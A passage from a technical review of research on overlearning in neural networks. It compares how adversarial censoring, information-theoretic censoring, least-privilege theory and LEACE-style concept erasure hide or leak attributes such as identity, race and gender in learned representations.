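Song and Shmatikov applied both methods to the last hidden layer of their networks, with $\gamma=1$, and then trained a new probe. They did not report results for the information-theoretic method on text.

| Dataset and attribute | Task accuracy: uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic | Probe accuracy: uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
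| Health, age | 84.33% | 80.16% | 82.63% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 26.60% |
| UTKFace, race | 90.38% | 90.15% | 88.15% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 53.30% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.77% | 97.90% | 97.66% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 10.61% |
| Places365, scene type | 91.41% | 90.84% | 89.82% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 2.29% |
| Twitter, author | 76.22% | 57.97% | – | 38.46% | 34.27% | – |
| Yelp, author | 57.81% | 56.79% | – | 33.09% | 27.32% | – |
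| PIPA, same photograph | 77.34% | 52.02% | 29.64% | 87.95% | 69.96% | 82.02% |

Places365 is the clearest case against the claim that overlearning is intrinsic. Information-theoretic censoring cut probe accuracy on scene type from 31.03% to 2.29% and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. If the 365 scene types were equally common, someone who knew only whether a scene was indoors could guess its type correctly $2/365=0.55\%$ of the time, so a little extra information remained after censoring, but most of it was gone. FaceScrub also counts against the claim, because the same method removed over two thirds of the probe's accuracy on identity while reducing the gender classifier's accuracy by 1.1 points.

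Twitter and PIPA fit the claim better. On Twitter, censoring lowered performance by 18 points on the task and only 4 on the attribute. On PIPA, both methods severely damaged face recognition. UTKFace is in between. Race became less decodable with almost no loss on the task, but neither method pushed the probe below 53%, and gender alone could explain at most 46%.

Stronger censoring didn't help. With larger values of $\gamma$, accuracy on the main task fell on FaceScrub and Twitter while probe accuracy fell slightly or not at all, and on UTKFace and Yelp the probe became more accurate. A larger $\lambda$ stopped some networks from learning their task and still didn't hide the attribute. Song and Shmatikov say this happened because the term for rebuilding the input dominated the other terms and kept information about the input in the representation.

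### When the objective works against the task

In FaceScrub, Places365 and presumably Twitter, the attribute determines the label, and this creates a problem for adversarial censoring. Suppose a representation reveals the label and nothing else. Compared with a constant representation, it lowers the task's log loss by the uncertainty in the label, $H(y)$. But knowing someone's gender also halves the list of people they could be. When the attribute determines the label, this lowers an ideal discriminator's log loss by exactly $H(y)$ too. The encoder's net benefit from revealing the label is therefore

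$$(1-\gamma)\,H(y)$$

At $\gamma=1$ the benefit is zero, so learning the task does not improve the objective. A real discriminator is weaker than the ideal one, which may be why the FaceScrub classifier in the table still learned gender.

This may explain the most dramatic result, which came when Song and Shmatikov also censored the earlier layers of the FaceScrub classifier, since someone re-purposing a network can start from any layer. At $\gamma=1$, censoring the first layer lowered gender accuracy by 45.25 points, and censoring the third lowered it by 45.20. Subtracting either loss from 98.77% leaves about 53.5%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. These networks had stopped learning altogether. At $\gamma=0.75$ the losses were only 4.5 and 1.9 points. The calculation predicts this jump between the two settings, so the 45-point loss is poor evidence that recognising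 gender requires identity.

The weakest setting, $\gamma=0.5$, gives a more useful test. Censoring the first layer lowered the gender score by 1.7 points. The researchers then re-purposed the network to recognise people, starting from different layers. It did worse than a network trained from scratch from every layer except the fourth, where it did half a point better. So early censoring removed the advantage over training from scratch with little loss on gender, though these comparisons are as noisy as the earlier re-purposing results.

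Censoring the last layer instead left an advantage of up to 7 points in the layers before it. This asymmetry is expected because no layer can recover information that earlier layers have lost. A weaker form of the claim is also most plausible for early layers, because they have to pass on the information that later layers use.

Song and Shmatikov add that no known technique can censor an attribute that is missing from the training data, such as race in a classifier trained on faces of one race. A discriminator needs examples that differ in the attribute, but a developer could collect a separate labelled set, as the attacker does. The penalty on $I(z;x)$ needs no attribute labels. Raising $\beta$, which strengthens that penalty, lowered probe accuracy but sometimes stopped the network from learning its task.

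### Recovering censored information

A new probe may also miss an attribute that a censored representation still contains. Song and Shmatikov therefore trained an auxiliary network to predict the attribute from uncensored inputs. They trained another network to convert each censored representation into the auxiliary network's representation of the same input, and applied the probe to the result.

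After adversarial censoring, this raised accuracy on race from 53.28% to 59.38%, on scene type from 12.56% to 19.71%, and on FaceScrub identity from 30.23% to 40.37%. (The reported gain for identity is 12.24 points, but the two accuracies differ by 10.14.) After information-theoretic censoring, the gains were smaller, from 2.29% to 3.10% on scene type and from 10.61% to 16.40% on identity.

The conversion can't add information about the input, so the censored representation must already have contained everything needed for the recovered accuracy. The method is a better way to train a probe. The 40.37% is higher than the 33.65% for the uncensored network, probably because the ordinary probe underestimated how much both networks reveal about identity, rather than because censoring made the network reveal more. A fair comparison would apply the conversion to the uncensored representation as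 well.

An existing network's failure to detect an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to alter images so that only one chosen classifier can use them. On CIFAR-100, that classifier kept up to 72.23% accuracy, while other networks trained to recognise the same 100 classes scored below 2%. Information about the class was therefore still in the altered images, but in a form the other networks couldn't use. Guo and colleagues did not test networks retrained on the altered images, as a probe would be.

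### The least-privilege theorem

Censoring targets one attribute at a time. A more ambitious goal is a representation that reveals only the label. This goal is based on the security principle that a program should have only the privileges it needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that, under a common condition, no useful representation can achieve this.

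They measure leakage by how much the representation improves the best possible guess of an attribute. Someone who knows the label can already make the guess that the label-only baseline describes, and Stadler and colleagues call its accuracy the *fundamental leakage*. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with a limit of $b$ bits if, for every attribute $s$,

$$\frac{\text{best accuracy in guessing } s \text{ from } z \text{ and } y}{\text{best accuracy in guessing } s \text{ from } y}\le 2^{b}$$

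Usefulness is again the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the task accuracy to the accuracy of the majority guess. The theorem assumes that, for every input, every label has a probability above zero. Under that condition, a representation whose usefulness is greater than $b$ bits can't satisfy the principle with a limit of $b$.

Suppose a network predicts a balanced yes-or-no label with 90% accuracy. Its usefulness is

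$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}=\log_2 1.8\approx0.85\text{ bits}$$

So some attribute can be guessed correctly at least 1.8 times as often from the representation and the label together as from the label alone.

The theorem applies equally to a representation that contains only the predicted label, so it doesn't prove that overlearning is intrinsic. Suppose a network predicts "yes" for half of 100 equally common photographs and "no" for the rest, and each prediction is right with probability 90%. Someone who knows only a photograph's true label can identify the photograph 1.8% of the time. Knowing the prediction as well narrows the choice to 50 photographs and raises this to 2%. The ratio is only 1.11, so identity isn't the attribute that the theorem guarantees.

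To find one that is, suppose each photograph holds nine ticket numbers when its label matches the prediction and one when it doesn't. The attribute is a number drawn at random from those the photograph holds. The definition allows this, because an attribute may depend on the input, the label and chance. Given the label, there are $50\times9+50\times1=500$ equally likely tickets, so the best guess is right 0.2% of the time. With the prediction, there are 450 possible tickets when it matches the label and 50 when it doesn't:

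$$0.9\times\frac{1}{450}+0.1\times\frac{1}{50}=0.4\%$$

The accuracy has doubled, which is more than the theorem requires, but the guess is still almost always wrong. The attribute is meaningless, and the network has learned nothing beyond its task.

The proof shows why such attributes are enough. If a network always gives the same input the same representation, its worst-case leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different representations. A predicted label with two values leaks one bit, and a network that gives each of many inputs its own vector leaks far more, trained or not. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that training adds rich concepts to a representation, but it does rule out any guarantee that a useful representation will reveal strictly nothing else.

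If the input always determines the label, the theorem doesn't apply. The network can output the label itself, which reveals nothing beyond the label. But if the predictions in the example were wrong once in a million times instead of once in ten, they would still double the accuracy of guessing a suitable ticket attribute. For the identity of the photograph, the ratio would fall from 1.11 to 1.000001. So leakage about ordinary attributes can shrink as the labels become less uncertain, even though the worst case doesn't change.

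Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least privilege can't be an alternative to local differential privacy that loses less accuracy. Local differential privacy limits how much more likely any output can be for one input than for another, and they prove that a limit of $b$ bits implies least privilege with the same limit. But the converse is false. A network that outputs its prediction but flips it 10% of the time leaks 0.85 bits by the least-privilege measure, while the same output needs a limit of $\log_2(0.9/0.1)=3.2$ bits under local differential privacy. To get that limit down to 0.85, the network would have to flip its prediction 36% of the time. At the same number of bits, least privilege can therefore reduce accuracy much less, though it also guarantees less.

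### Censoring one attribute and exposing another

In the same paper, Stadler and colleagues also studied attributes that people do care about. They trained networks on 12 tasks from LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs, and used the other labels as attributes. For every task, the representation improved guesses about at least one attribute more than it did guesses about the task's own label. For example, a network trained to detect smiling revealed whether the person was White.

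They then censored the attribute that leaked most in each network. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, and again at least one attribute leaked more than the task gained. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. On a dataset of personal incomes, two of four attributes still leaked more than the task gained after a different censoring method was used.

A result above the line is less striking than it sounds, because the possible gain depends on how common the attribute's values are. If 80% of people in the photographs smile, even a perfect smile detector gains only $\log_2(1/0.8)=0.32$ bits, whereas the gain can reach one bit for an evenly split attribute. The theorem also doesn't imply that the leaking attribute will be among a dozen labelled ones, so these results are separate evidence and don't confirm it. Without an untrained baseline, they don't show whether the networks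 learned the attributes or just passed them on.

The rise in another attribute is more informative, since leftover information alone wouldn't explain why censoring one attribute makes another easier to decode. The network may switch to other features to do its task, as the digit-and-photograph networks switched to the photographs when Yunis blocked the digits. In that case, censoring race might make age easier to decode. A developer who wants to hide several attributes would have to censor them together and probe for all of them afterwards.

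### Erasing an attribute after training

Researchers can edit a network's representations after training instead of training it to hide an attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at an attribute, under any convex loss (such as log loss), if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. Their method, also called LEACE, makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, it rescales the activations to account for correlations between them, then removes one direction.

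The researchers tested the method on short biographies, using BERT's last layer. After the edit, a linear probe predicted gender only at chance level, while accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. So a linear classifier doesn't need gender to recognise professions fairly well. But when they trained a new profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy was 78.1% and the gap rose again to 0.158.

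Erasing an attribute harms a model's performance much more when the task relies on that attribute. To remove part-of-speech information from language models, the researchers applied LEACE at every layer in turn. They had to fit each edit after making the previous ones, because a non-linear layer can make information readable to a linear probe when it wasn't before. The loss of three LLaMA models rose from 0.62–0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73–1.96, whereas removing the same number of random directions barely changed it. Grammar helps to predict the next word, so this result fits the claim that some attributes are intrinsic to a task, at least in the linear form in which these models had learned them.

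The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose a unit is always 0 for one group and equally often −1 or 1 for the other. Both groups average zero, but a probe that squares the activation can tell them apart. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding an attribute from all non-linear probes without destroying other information is intractable in general, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

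Later work tries to erase attributes so that non-linear models cannot recover them either. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the representation gradually and measure how well it still supports the task at each stage. They report that erasure harms the task less in more capable models, whose representations separate attributes better. That would fit the conjecture that varied training gives irrelevant features their own directions, and it would mean that the harm depends on the model as well as the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes adversarial erasers as often incomplete and unstable. It derives a guarantee for a network that can rebuild its input from the attribute and a representation independent of that attribute, which is close to the aim of information-theoretic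 censoring.

### Erasing an attribute that correlates with the label

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that erasure can miss its target when the attribute and the label are correlated. The earlier example makes this concrete. Attribute $A$ holds for 80% of the inputs with $y=1$ and 40% of those with $y=0$. Suppose a representation has two units, one that equals $y$ and one that is 1 when $A$ holds and 0 otherwise. LEACE has to remove every correlation with $A$, including the part that comes from the label. What survives is a single score:

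$$y-0.417\,A$$

The score averages 0.25 both for inputs with $A$ and for inputs without it, so a linear probe for $A$ fails. But when $y=1$, the score is 0.58 or 1 depending on whether $A$ holds, and when $y=0$, it is −0.42 or 0. Anyone who knows the label can therefore determine $A$ from the score without error. A non-linear probe can determine $A$ without the label, because all four values are different.

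Deleting the second unit would have been better. The representation would then reveal only $y$, from which $A$ can be guessed correctly 70% of the time. But because $y$ correlates with $A$, this representation would fail LEACE's test. He and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no label and attribute are correlated, no representation can pass the linear test both overall and within each label while keeping any linear information about the label. This may be why the gender gap returned in the biographies, since the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

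Their version of LEACE removes only the differences linked to the attribute among examples with the same label. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, a probe for the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Ordinary LEACE also made linear classifiers less accurate on the diagnosis. The new version recovered most of that accuracy and left the tube about as detectable among patients with the same diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did.

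The X-ray result also calls for caution with the label-only baseline, because a probe that scores below it may only be recovering the label poorly. When the attribute and label are closely related, probing among inputs that share a label is safer.

### Suppressed features that stay recoverable

Another approach is to train a network to stop outputting an attribute. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied what remains in a network after such training. They used a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs the features from those numbers. They placed two features, $A$ and $B$, in opposite directions along the same line, then penalised the output for $B$.

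With the encoder fixed, the output for $B$ fell almost to zero, and its AUC for detecting $B$ fell to 0.505, about chance. Restoring only the constant added to $B$'s weighted sum raised the AUC to 0.815. This is possible because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. For example, if the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-1.2)$ and the feature's strength $b$ never exceeds 1, the output is always zero, even though the weighted sum still rises with $b$. Changing the constant to −0.1 makes the output rise with $b$ again once $b$ exceeds 0.1.

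LEACE did remove $B$ from these representations (the AUC afterwards was 0.502), but it also more than doubled the error in rebuilding $A$, because $A$ shared the same line. Editing a shared representation can therefore remove more than intended. Penalising the output had left $A$ untouched, but training only the output may remove nothing.

The information survived in the first experiment because the encoder couldn't change. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe made of decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced that probe's AUC to 0.502, so the remaining information was faint.

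$B$ faded even without the penalty on it. When the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, the length of $B$'s weight vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. It stayed at 0.2 when they repeated this training with $B$ absent from every input. Because $B$ was independent of the other features, its activity could only disturb their outputs, and gradient descent shrank its weights to reduce the disturbance. An irrelevant input to a linear network fades for the same reason, but in that case a single output could remove it from only one of 100 directions. Here, 15 outputs shared four hidden units, so almost any weight on $B$ disturbed at least one of them.
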